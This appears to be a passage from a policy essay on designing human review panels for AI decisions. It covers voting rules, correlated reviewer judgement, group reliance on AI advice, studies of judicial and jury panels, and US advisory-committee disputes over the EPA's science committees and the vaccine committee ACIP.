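The voting rule changes how many errors a panel catches, even when the reviewers' skill stays the same. If three reviewers each independently miss 40 per cent of errors and any one of them may override the AI, an error gets through only when all three miss it, which happens in 6.4 per cent of cases (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). If an override requires a unanimous vote, the panel catches an error only when all three spot it.

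The best voting rule depends on which mistake does more harm. Suppose 50 of 1,000 decisions are wrong. Compared with majority voting, letting any one reviewer override catches about 14 more errors but blocks about 231 more correct decisions. Letting one reviewer override is therefore better only if missing an error does more than 16 times as much harm as blocking a correct decision. Requiring a unanimous vote to override is better than a majority only if missing an error does less than about 1.2 times as much harm as blocking a correct decision.

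When an AI decision could do serious and irreversible harm, it should go ahead only if every reviewer approves it. On a panel of three, this means any one reviewer can override the decision. The AI Act's two-person rule for face matches works this way. But when reviewers can take away a benefit that the software has granted, the claimant is safer if the reviewers have to agree before they override the decision.

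A single objection can send a case to someone else for a closer look instead of blocking the decision permanently. In the example, about 304 of the 1,000 cases would get a second review, including 47 of the 50 errors. A needless objection would then take some extra time, but it would overturn a correct decision only if the second reviewer also made a mistake.

### When the reviewers saw the same AI output first

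Now suppose the three reviewers see the AI's output before they read the file. In half of the cases, this leads them all to the same judgement, which is as good as one reviewer's. In the other half, they still judge independently.

| Objections needed | Wrong decisions caught | Right decisions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 76.8% | 18.6% |
| Two of the three | 62.4% | 6.4% |
| All three | 40.8% | 5.1% |

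The any-one rule loses the most, because it depends on one reviewer noticing what the others missed. The share of errors that get past the panel rises from 6.4 to 23.2 per cent. Under unanimity, the panel catches more errors than before, but it also blocks about one right decision in 20, up from one in 1,000. When the reviewers share a judgement, the voting rule makes no difference because all three vote the same way. Adding members would not help much either. Even an enormous panel voting by majority would catch only 80 per cent of the errors, because its members would still share a single judgement in half of the cases.

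The any-one rule still catches the most errors, so the argument about the burden of agreement holds. But an agency loses much of the rule's benefit if it shows every panel member the AI's answer first.

Shared judgement also makes unanimous approval less reassuring. If 5 per cent of the AI's decisions are wrong and the reviewers are independent, a decision they all approve has about a 0.5 per cent chance of being wrong. If they share a judgement in half of the cases, the chance is about 1.5 per cent. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, make the same point about people who consult several AI systems. Users cannot tell from the votes alone whether unanimous advisers are right or wrong, and advisers with similar weaknesses will be unanimously wrong more often than independent ones.

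A split vote, by contrast, can make a panel look less reliable than it is. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that if 20 independent advisers are each right 90 per cent of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two advisers will disagree with the rest about 61 per cent of the time. A divided safety board may therefore be working well, but a narrow majority is less likely to be right than a wide one. With 14 advisers who are each right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is right in about 94 per cent of cases overall, but in only about 85 per cent of those that split 8 to 6.

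### Voting against one's own judgement

The voting rule may also change how members vote. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed this for juries in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998). If a conviction requires unanimity, a juror's vote matters only when all the others have voted to convict. A juror with doubts may reason that, in that case, the others must have seen strong evidence of guilt, so she should vote to convict too. If enough jurors think like this, unanimity can protect innocent defendants less well than a majority rule would.

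A reviewer on the three-member panel faces the same problem if an override has to be unanimous. If she sees nothing wrong with a decision, her vote matters only when both her colleagues object. If reviewers judge independently and 5 per cent of decisions are wrong, a decision is wrong about 46 per cent of the time when exactly two of the three see a problem. So if missing an error is even slightly worse than blocking a right decision, she should object to a decision that looks fine to her. If the panel records only final votes, no one could tell from them that she saw no problem. Real reviewers may not be so calculating, and if they can talk before voting, she can ask what her colleagues saw.

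### Does one colleague change how judges vote?

US federal appeals courts provide good evidence on mixed panels because they usually decide cases in groups of three judges, assigned more or less at random. In *Are Judges Political?* (2006), Cass Sunstein, David Schkade, Lisa Ellman and Andres Sawicki studied more than 6,000 decisions on politically contested subjects. They classed each judge's vote as liberal or conservative and noted the party of the president who appointed the judge.

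Judges' votes depended on their colleagues' party as well as their own. Democratic appointees who sat with two other Democratic appointees cast liberal votes about 60% of the time, while Republican appointees who sat with two other Republican appointees did so about a third of the time. The difference was much smaller on mixed panels, where a Democratic appointee with two Republican colleagues voted roughly the same way as a Republican appointee with two Democratic ones. In cases about abortion and the death penalty, however, judges' votes differed by party but hardly changed with their colleagues.

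As in Angelova and colleagues' study of bail decisions, random assignment means that mixed and unmixed panels get similar cases on average, so differences between the cases are unlikely to explain the difference in votes. But Adam Chilton and Marin Levy found evidence in *Challenging the Randomness of Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals* (2015) that some of the courts did not assign judges strictly at random.

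*Untangling the Causal Effects of Sex on Judging* (2010), by Christina Boyd, Lee Epstein and Andrew Martin, examined how women judges affect decisions. Random assignment gave male and female judges comparable cases, but the judges still differed in other ways. The women, for instance, were more likely to be Democratic appointees. The study therefore compared men and women who were similar in party and other characteristics.

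Of 13 areas of law, only sex discrimination showed consistent differences between male and female judges. In these cases, a male judge was about 10 percentage points less likely than a comparable female judge to side with the person alleging discrimination. When a woman sat with them, men's likelihood of siding with that person rose by somewhat more than 10 points. On a panel of two men and one woman, most of her effect on the result could therefore come through her colleagues' votes.

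### Black members of Florida jury pools

In *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials* (2012), Shamena Anwar, Patrick Bayer and Randi Hjalmarsson found a similar effect among jurors. They studied more than 700 felony trials in two Florida counties between 2000 and 2010, and compared them by the racial makeup of the jury pool, the group of about 27 people from which the lawyers and judge chose a jury.

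| Jury pool | Black defendants convicted | White defendants convicted |
|---|---|---|
| No Black members | 81% | 66% |
| At least one Black member | 71% | 73% |

The gap in conviction rates between Black and white defendants disappeared when the jury pool had at least one Black member. Juries from these pools convicted white defendants more often than juries from pools with no Black members, so general leniency does not explain the change.

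The study compared pools because the membership of a pool depends largely on who happens to get a summons for that day. The jury is not a random sample, because lawyers on both sides can remove people they expect to vote against them. A Black member of the pool can affect the verdict without sitting on the jury, because a prosecutor who uses one of a limited number of challenges to remove her has one fewer to use on somebody else. The figures therefore show the effect of a more mixed pool, not only the effect of a Black juror's arguments in the jury room. They also come from only two counties, where most pools had few Black members or none.

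### Why would one person make a difference?

Researchers have proposed several ways a new member could change a panel's decisions. The new member may have information that the others lack. Boyd and colleagues think their results fit this explanation best, because women judges may know more about discrimination at work but have no such advantage in most other areas of law. A new member may also change deliberation, because members who expect disagreement may prepare more carefully or avoid an argument they would not want to defend in front of a particular colleague.

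A third possibility is that the majority moderates its decision to avoid a dissent. A dissenting judge can publicly explain what the majority got wrong, and a higher court may read that explanation. Frank Cross and Emerson Tiller tested this idea in *Judicial Partisanship and Obedience to Legal Doctrine* (1998), a study of the federal appeals court in Washington. They looked at cases where legal doctrine required the judges to accept a government agency's interpretation of the law, but the panel's majority probably disliked the result. Panels followed the doctrine about a third of the time when all their members came from one party, and about three-fifths of the time when one member came from the other party.

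Judges may also bargain. A judge in the minority might agree not to dissent if the majority narrows its ruling, or might give way on a case that matters little to her. This would help explain the exceptions Sunstein and colleagues found, such as abortion cases, where judges have so little influence on each other. That pattern makes more sense if judges usually go along with colleagues to avoid a quarrel, but refuse when they feel strongly, than if they influence each other mainly through new information.

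If a member improves an AI review panel's decisions mainly by adding information, the panel needs someone who knows the people or the technology affected, such as a former benefits claimant or a security engineer. If the benefit comes from the threat of dissent, that person also needs the right to publish her disagreement, or at least to send it to somebody who can act on it. The studies of judges cannot show which matters more, because each judge on these courts has both her knowledge and the right to dissent.

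### Do groups rely more on AI advice?

Most experiments on AI advice test people who work alone. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) is an early exception. It compared 93 individuals with 92 groups of two or three people. The participants, who were online volunteers, saw each defendant's profile and a prediction from COMPAS, the tool in the *Loomis* case, and predicted whether the defendant would reoffend. The groups discussed each case in a chatroom and had to agree on an answer.

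| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI overall | 60% | 73% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Rejected the AI when it was right | 37% | 24% |
| Correct predictions | 55.3% | 57.8% |

The groups followed the AI more often than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, so they caught fewer of its errors. They were not significantly more accurate, because the losses from following bad advice largely offset the gains from following good advice. Groups were only 1.8 percentage points less accurate about Black defendants than about white ones, compared with 14 points for individuals.

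In the chat logs, some members proposed that they "just go with the machine" when the group could not agree, which may be one reason why groups relied on the AI. The AI had no vote, but a group that used it to break ties in effect gave it the casting vote. Requiring consensus makes this more tempting, because a majority vote would have settled any disagreement among three people without the AI's help.

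Groups whose members judged defendants in different ways followed the AI in 60 per cent of cases, compared with 75 per cent for more uniform groups. The diverse groups were not more accurate, however, and Chiang and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the difference, because only 13 groups counted as diverse.

Later work is more favourable to groups but does not repeat this comparison. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with child-protection teams that used an algorithm, suggests that teamwork may have contributed to the tool's success, but it could not compare teams with individuals directly. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), human quiz teams played with two AI systems that sometimes disagreed. When a team's own first answer was correct, wrong AI advice led it to change that answer only 1.7 per cent of the time. But when both AIs gave the same wrong answer, the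 figure rose above 10 per cent.

The quiz teams may have resisted bad advice better because they had their own answer to defend. In a pilot for the 2023 experiment, people without AI advice were right only 47.5 per cent of the time, so most had little reason to trust themselves over COMPAS. The rise when two AIs agreed suggests a risk for panels that use a second model to check the first. If both models have similar training, their agreement may persuade people while adding little evidence.

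### Can an assigned dissenter help?

A group can appoint a devil's advocate, a member who argues against whatever the others favour. People often find the role uncomfortable, and they may argue weakly because they do not believe what they are saying. Several researchers have therefore given the role to a large language model.

In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested an LLM devil's advocate with 120 groups. Members first predicted on their own whether a defendant would reoffend. They then saw an AI's prediction, discussed the case and voted again, and the majority's answer became the group's decision. Some groups had no devil's advocate. In the others, it argued against either the AI's prediction or the majority's first opinion, and it either asked questions only at the start or took part throughout.

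Only the version of the devil's advocate that argued against the AI throughout the discussion significantly improved accuracy. The gain was small and only just statistically significant (p = 0.047), and with four versions and several outcomes to compare, one such result could easily be luck. The main reason to have a dissenter on a review panel is to reduce reliance on wrong advice, but no version did so significantly. Arguing against the majority had no clear effect. Members of the most accurate groups rated their own performance lowest, and found their teammates less useful than members of groups without a devil's advocate did. A panel that judges its methods by its members' satisfaction might therefore drop a method that improves its accuracy.

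A dissenting AI may also help by making it easier for people to disagree. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior member of a group said of the AI devil's advocate, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". But another junior member doubted that the AI was worth the effort if the outcome stayed the same.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, studied 24 groups of three "senior" members and one "junior". In one condition, an AI regularly posted its own counterarguments, which improved the atmosphere and made participants more satisfied. In another, the junior could also send the AI a private objection, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors could not tell which messages came from the junior. Juniors took part more but felt less safe and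 less satisfied. An organisation should therefore be wary of using an anonymous channel as a substitute for protecting people who object openly.

The clearest improvement comes from an experiment in which the groups had no AI recommendation to judge. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 138 groups of three tried to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member had some information the others lacked, and each member's own information pointed to a different candidate, so they could identify the best one only by sharing what they knew. In some groups, an AI that did not know the right answer summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and challenged the group when it seemed to agree too quickly. All three members chose the best candidate in 56.5 per cent of these groups, compared with 32.6 per cent of groups without the AI.

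The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the challenges, because the AI also gave summaries and prompts. Part of the improvement may also reflect greater agreement, since a group counted as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate, and groups with the AI were much more likely to vote unanimously. Still, the result suggests that a chair who draws out what each member knows may help more than one who appoints a devil's advocate.

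### Counting votes before anyone talks

Panels can also keep the human and AI judgements separate. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using AI, using more than 41,000 human judgements from ten earlier datasets on subjects such as skin cancer, fake videos and rearrest. In the usual arrangement, a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. In the alternative, a person and the AI judge separately, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. This amounts to a majority vote among two people and the AI. The study simulated these panels by pairing up people who had judged the same case without AI.

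The independent votes were 4.45 percentage points more accurate overall than the answers of people who had seen the AI's advice, but about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. People who received wrong advice that contradicted their own correct answer usually ignored it. The tiebreaker, who had not already given an answer, rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47 per cent of the time. The independent votes were still more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77 per cent of cases.

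An agency that wants as many right decisions as possible could use this method, but a panel meant to stop harmful AI errors needs a different rule for disagreements. It could keep the independent judgements and hold the AI's decision whenever the first reviewer disagrees. In the data that Berger and colleagues used, people initially disagreed with the AI in about a third of cases. They disagreed with a wrong AI decision in 13 per cent of all cases and with a right one in 21 per cent, so roughly three of every eight holds would have stopped a real error. The delays may be too frequent for a system that sorts book reviews, but they would be reasonable for one that identifies suspects to arrest.

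## How do rules on appointment, conflicts of interest and removal change a panel's advice?

A well-designed voting rule does little to protect a panel's independence if one official can choose all its members or dismiss them when their advice is unwelcome. American law puts some limits on this power over committees that advise the federal government. Two recent disputes, one about pollution scientists and one about vaccine experts, tested those limits.

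### What the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) in 1972 after learning that the government's budget office was working closely with an advisory council of business officials from the major industries, on which consumers, workers and small firms had no seats. *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Wheeler* (Judge William Kayatta, 2020) describes this history and the Act's two main rules on membership. A committee must be "fairly balanced" in its members' points of view, given the work it has to do. The official who sets it up must also ensure that neither the appointing authority nor any special interest inappropriately influences its advice.

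The Act does not list the points of view that count or define how much influence is too much. It also gives nobody a right to sue, so people who object to a committee have to rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, under which courts can set aside agency decisions that are unlawful or arbitrary.

The federal appeals court in Boston rejected agencies' argument that courts should not judge a committee's balance. It said that courts can enforce "at least the outer boundaries" of the balance requirement. For example, a court could review an agency's policy that only people paid by a regulated business may serve. Most appeals courts that have considered the question take a similar view. But in a 2008 case about trade committees, the appeals court in San Francisco found no standard for judging balance in the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The appeals court in Denver has reviewed a committee's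 balance but found the Act's rule on influence too vague to apply.

A plaintiff is more likely to persuade a judge that an agency ignored the need for a balanced committee, or gave no reasons for its choices, than that the committee needs two more toxicologists.

### Grant holders at the Environmental Protection Agency

In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, then head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), barred scientists with current EPA grants from the agency's 22 advisory committees. The rule applied to anyone who led or co-led a funded project or would otherwise benefit substantially from a grant. It exempted state, tribal and local government agencies.

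The EPA had not previously treated a research grant as a financial conflict of interest. Its committees play no part in awarding grants, and a criminal law already stops members, with some exceptions, from working on particular matters that affect their own finances. Pruitt argued in his memo that scientists who receive money from the agency may lack independence when they advise it, or may appear to. That is a concern about influence from the appointing authority, one of two kinds that FACA mentions. Critics pointed to the other, influence from special interests, because the rule still let scientists who worked for regulated companies serve. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Rejects Trump Reforms of EPA Science Advisory Committees*, a post on a law professors' blog, describes Pruitt's aim as removing what he saw as a bias towards regulation.

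Scientists had to choose between their grants and their seats. Elizabeth Anne Sheppard, who teaches biostatistics at the University of Washington, gave up her role in a $3 million air pollution study to stay on the clean air committee. Another scientist refused to give up his grant for water quality research, and the EPA removed him from its Science Advisory Board, Courthouse News reported. The plaintiffs alleged that the number of industry-affiliated scientists on that board had tripled. Kayatta repeated this figure before any court had tested it, because judges at that stage of a case assume the complaint is accurate. But the EPA's lawyer acknowledged that some members had left because of the rule.

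The EPA lost in three courts in the spring of 2020. In March the Boston court allowed the scientists' lawsuit to go ahead. On 15 April a federal court in New York struck down the rule and refused to leave it in place while the agency looked for a better justification, according to National Law Review's *Three Strikes and the EPA’s Scientist Advisory Committees Directive May Be Out*. Six days later the appeals court in Washington ruled that the EPA had not reasonably explained its change of policy. This court took its legal standard from the government's regulations on committees, according to Justia's *Physicians for Social Responsibility v. Wheeler* (2020). The EPA lost mainly because it had not justified the change, so an exclusion with a better justification might have survived.

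The New York ruling let grant holders serve again but did not require the EPA to reconsider who was already on its committees. In 2021 the agency's new head, Michael Regan, dismissed all the members of the Science Advisory Board and the clean air committee and appointed others. Malone and Malone note in *ACIP Goes Back to Court* that some of the dismissed members sued under FACA and lost. When Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, his administration removed the members again. An administration that cannot defend an exclusion rule in court may therefore get a similar result by dismissing all the members and appointing new ones.

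### Do financial ties change how members vote?

The evidence about financial ties is much better for the FDA than for the EPA, because FDA committees vote on individual drugs and their members must disclose links to the companies affected. Peter Lurie and colleagues examined 221 meetings of 16 FDA drug committees, held between 2001 and 2004, in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (2006). At 73 per cent of the meetings, at least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict. About 28 per cent of members and voting consultants had one, but only 1 per cent of members stood aside.

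The study found a weak relationship between some kinds of conflict and how members voted. Lurie and colleagues then recounted the votes without the members who had conflicts. The new totals were less favourable to the drug at most meetings, but the majority never changed. Lurie worked for Public Citizen, a group that campaigned for stricter rules, so he had no obvious reason to play down the effect. But the recount removed only the votes of members with conflicts. If a heart specialist with a consulting contract persuaded three colleagues during the discussion, those colleagues' votes would still be in the new total.

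Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014) analysed a larger sample of nearly 16,000 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. It compared members who had different kinds of financial ties with those who had none. The last column of the table shows what the results would mean for a member who would otherwise vote for the company's drug half the time.

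| Member's financial ties | Odds of voting for the company, compared with no ties | Chance of voting for it |
|---|---|---|
| Only to the company whose drug is under review | 1.49 times | 60% |
| To that company and its competitors | 1.16 times (could easily be chance) | 54% |
| A place on that company's advisory board, and no competitor's | 4.97 times | 83% |

A company may invite people onto its advisory board because they already think well of its drug, so these differences do not prove that money changed anyone's vote. Either way, a committee that includes several of them is more likely to approve the drug. One such member would add only about a third of a vote on average, which matters only when the vote is close. Pham-Kanter's results are therefore compatible with Lurie's recount.

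### What strict exclusion costs

Experts with the most financial ties are often also the most knowledgeable. Emmett Clinic's *Courts Strike Down EPA Advisory Committee Directive* (2020) summarises court briefs in which former EPA officials and other experts argued that scientists compete hard for EPA grants, so the winners are likely to be leaders in their fields. Drug companies likewise prefer to consult prominent specialists. This argument is plausible, but the courts did not base their rulings on any measurement of whether the excluded scientists gave better advice than their replacements.

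Suppose specialists with no ties correctly reject 75 per cent of the drugs that do not work, and non-specialists reject 65 per cent. If Pham-Kanter's odds apply, a specialist with ties only to the drug's maker would reject about 67 per cent, slightly more than the non-specialist. A specialist on the maker's advisory board would reject only about 38 per cent. In this example the FDA should exclude the board member but keep the other specialist, and it would lose a lot by excluding specialists who work for several rival companies. The calculation assumes that the ties cause the difference and that they affect votes on good and bad drugs equally, but her study does not establish either assumption.

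In 2007 Congress made the FDA grant fewer waivers to committee members with conflicts of interest. It dropped that requirement in 2012, after complaints that the agency could not fill its committees. Safety boards at AI companies will face the same problem, because many of the people who understand advanced models have worked for, or received money from, one of a few developers. The cooling-off rules proposed for embedded assessors cover future jobs, but a board would also need a rule on past jobs, shares and research grants.

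### The health secretary replaces the vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, on who should get which vaccines. On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members.

Kennedy said that the members' financial ties to drug companies had damaged public trust, according to *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers as Lawsuit Challenging Previous Panel Members Drags*, a newsletter article from Children's Health Defense, the anti-vaccine group he used to chair. His department also objected that the previous administration had appointed all 17 members, and that without the dismissals the new administration could not have chosen a majority until 2028. Aaron Siri, a lawyer who has represented Kennedy, argues in *My Perspective on the ACIP Lawsuit*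 that the old committee cared about promoting vaccines and hardly at all about their safety, and that the new members therefore brought some balance.

The claim about money was much weaker in 2025 than it would have been a generation earlier. In an August research letter in the medical journal *JAMA*, Genevieve Kanter, who wrote the 2014 study and now publishes under a shorter name, and colleagues reported that the share of ACIP members declaring a conflict had fallen from about 43 per cent in 2000 to 5 per cent in 2024. If conflicts were the problem, Kennedy could have dismissed the few members who had them. The complaint about viewpoints is harder to test, because a committee that repeatedly recommends vaccines may be biased or may be following the evidence.

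Kennedy named the first replacements two days after the dismissals and added more in September, January and February. Brian Murphy, the Boston judge who heard a lawsuit over the new committee, describes in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) how officials used to choose members. They invited applications widely, asked for references and conflict-of-interest forms, and had a steering committee review the candidates. This took about two years. The new process took less than four months, even if it began on the day Kennedy took office.

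Murphy found that only six of the 15 members on the committee when he ruled seemed to have meaningful experience of vaccines. Two of those six were recent appointees whose qualifications he assumed for the purposes of the ruling. The other nine included a psychiatrist, a transplant surgeon and an emergency doctor, whose expertise in their own fields he did not question.

### What the new members voted for

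The committee departed from its earlier advice in three votes in 2025. In June it recommended against flu vaccines containing thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative. In September it stopped recommending routine COVID-19 vaccination and advised patients to decide with their doctors. In December it voted 8 to 3 for individual decisions on hepatitis B vaccination, including the birth dose, for babies whose mothers test negative for the virus. It had previously recommended vaccinating nearly all newborns.

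All three recommendations took effect through changes to the official vaccination schedules. ACIP only advises, but several laws attach consequences to its recommendations. Once the CDC adopts a recommendation, most private insurers must cover the vaccine free of charge. Public programmes for veterans, poorer families and uninsured children also rely on ACIP's lists.

When a vaccine is moved from routine use to individual decisions, doctors no longer give it by default and have to discuss it first. Doctors told the court that nobody pays them for that time. The move does not in itself end free coverage, but it may change who pays for injuries. A federal fund compensates people hurt by vaccines that the CDC recommends for routine use in children or pregnant women, which largely spares doctors and manufacturers from lawsuits. Kennedy warned the American Academy of Pediatrics, which had published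 its own vaccine schedule, that doctors who departed from the official one would lose this protection. Murphy agreed that changes to the schedule affect liability, but did not decide how much a move to individual decisions affects it.

The new members very probably changed the committee's advice, since the membership had changed much more than the evidence on newborns and hepatitis B. It is less clear that the committee gained any influence over Kennedy. In May 2025, before the dismissals, he ordered the CDC, without consulting the committee, to stop recommending COVID-19 vaccines for healthy children and pregnant women. In January 2026, at the president's direction, the CDC cut the number of vaccines it recommended for all children from 17 to 11, and Kennedy's appointees to the committee played no part in that decision.

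### A judge freezes the committee

The pediatricians' academy and other medical groups sued in July 2025 and later asked the court to suspend the new appointments and votes. On 16 March 2026, Judge Murphy suspended the January schedule, the appointments of 13 members and all the votes they had taken. His order is preliminary, which means he thought the groups were likely to win but had not given a final judgment.

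The government had argued that the committee was balanced because its members had advanced degrees and a wide range of clinical and research backgrounds. Murphy answered that FACA requires balance in relation to the committee's work on vaccines, and that people without vaccine expertise do not represent a point of view among vaccine experts. The government also claimed that courts could not review its decisions on the vaccine schedule at all. Its lawyer told Murphy, in answer to his question, that this would include a policy of encouraging people to catch measles.

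Retsef Levi, one of the suspended members, told Children's Health Defense that he did not see how a judge was qualified to assess the members' expertise. But Murphy used the standard set by the committee's charter and the department's own plan for a balanced membership, and the government had given him little besides the short biographies on the committee's website. Siri, who supports the dismissals, also criticises the government's lawyers for filing no evidence of the members' credentials.

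The meaning of balance raises a harder objection. If Kennedy is right that nearly all vaccine experts share a bias, limiting the committee to them prevents him from correcting it. But if he is wrong, a secretary who can appoint outsiders whenever he distrusts the experts can get whatever advice he likes. FACA does not settle this, because it requires balance both in points of view and in relation to the committee's work. Murphy relied mainly on expertise and on the department's failure to follow its own procedures. He did not rule on whether Kennedy had improperly influenced the committee, so the case does little to clarify the Act's second rule.

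Murphy had also asked whether FACA still covered ACIP after a 2025 Supreme Court ruling on another health panel whose recommendations oblige insurers to pay. Both sides agreed that it did. According to the government's *Defendants’ Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026), the medical groups' reason was that ACIP's recommendations affect coverage only after the head of the CDC adopts them.

The government appealed only the suspension of the 13 members and accepted the suspension of the schedule and the votes for the time being. At a hearing on 6 October 2026, its lawyer, Matthew Zorn, said Kennedy wanted to appoint a new committee but expected another court challenge if he did. Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026) reports that the chief judge, David Barron, thought Murphy had not explained what harm the suspension was meant to prevent. But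 Murphy had deliberately left Kennedy free to appoint a lawful committee, so the long delay was partly the government's choice.

The appeal was still pending in November. *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline*, a newsletter article by Jaxen that favours Kennedy's programme, reports that by then the CDC had published a call for nominations, cancelled three meetings and scheduled the next for late February 2027. The committee still could not meet in early December.

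A frozen committee cannot recommend new vaccines. In August 2026 the FDA approved a flu vaccine from Moderna for people aged 50 and over. Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen* explains that private insurers do not have to cover it without a recommendation, so some patients have paid for it themselves. People on Medicare get it free because Congress wrote flu vaccine coverage into Medicare law. Older recommendations still stand, and the insurers' trade association has promised that its members will honour them until the end of 2027.

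### Terms, removal and staggered appointments

Fixed terms are supposed to let members give unwelcome advice without losing their seats. They don't protect members if the appointing authority can end a term early, as the dismissals at the EPA and ACIP show. Members who hope for reappointment may feel pressure even if nobody can cut their terms short. In *Are Appointed Judges Strategic Too?* (2009), Joanna Shepherd found that state supreme court judges who depended on a governor or legislature for reappointment were more likely to vote in favor of those branches in court. A single long term, with no reappointment, removes this incentive, though nobody has tested how well it works for advisory panels.

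Staggered appointments slow a takeover of a panel. If 17 members serve four-year terms that end at regular intervals, a new secretary fills about four seats a year and needs just over two years to appoint a majority. Kennedy's department complained about having to wait until 2028 for a majority, which suggests that staggering does restrain a new administration. But staggering spreads influence evenly only if officials fill seats as they fall vacant, and the previous administration had appointed 13 of the 17 members in 2024 alone.

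Neither rule works without a limit on dismissals. If members could be removed only for cause, an official would have to show misconduct, incapacity or neglect of duty. The argument for this limit is strong, but the two American disputes happened without such protection, so they don't show what difference it would have made. The limit would also make a badly chosen member harder to remove.

In the United States, the Constitution may rule out this protection against dismissal for some panels. The Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management*, the case Murphy asked about, upheld the way the health secretary appoints members of the other panel partly because he can dismiss them at will. Private companies don't face this constraint and could write the protection into a safety board's charter. It would help most where the people under review would otherwise choose or dismiss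 the reviewers. That might be the case at OpenAI, where most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

### Who proposes the members, and what must they disclose?

Outside nomination limits the appointing authority to candidates whom others have put forward. ACIP's old process was a weaker form of this: professional bodies could suggest candidates and a steering committee screened them, but the secretary made the appointments. After Kennedy abandoned that process, the committee ended up with far fewer vaccine experts, though he might have chosen the same people from a longer list. Nominating bodies may pick people who think as they do, and Kennedy's supporters say something close to this had happened at ACIP. In theory, using several nominating bodies with different interests would reduce that risk.

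A panel loses much less expertise by disclosing members' conflicts of interest than by excluding those members. Readers can then make allowances for the members' ties, though they may not allow enough. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had a better view of it. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. When these advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. The result may not apply to panels reviewing drug trials, because the task is very different and committee members have reputations to protect. Disclosure also let Pham-Kanter work out which ties were associated with biased votes, and an agency could use findings like hers to decide whom to exclude.
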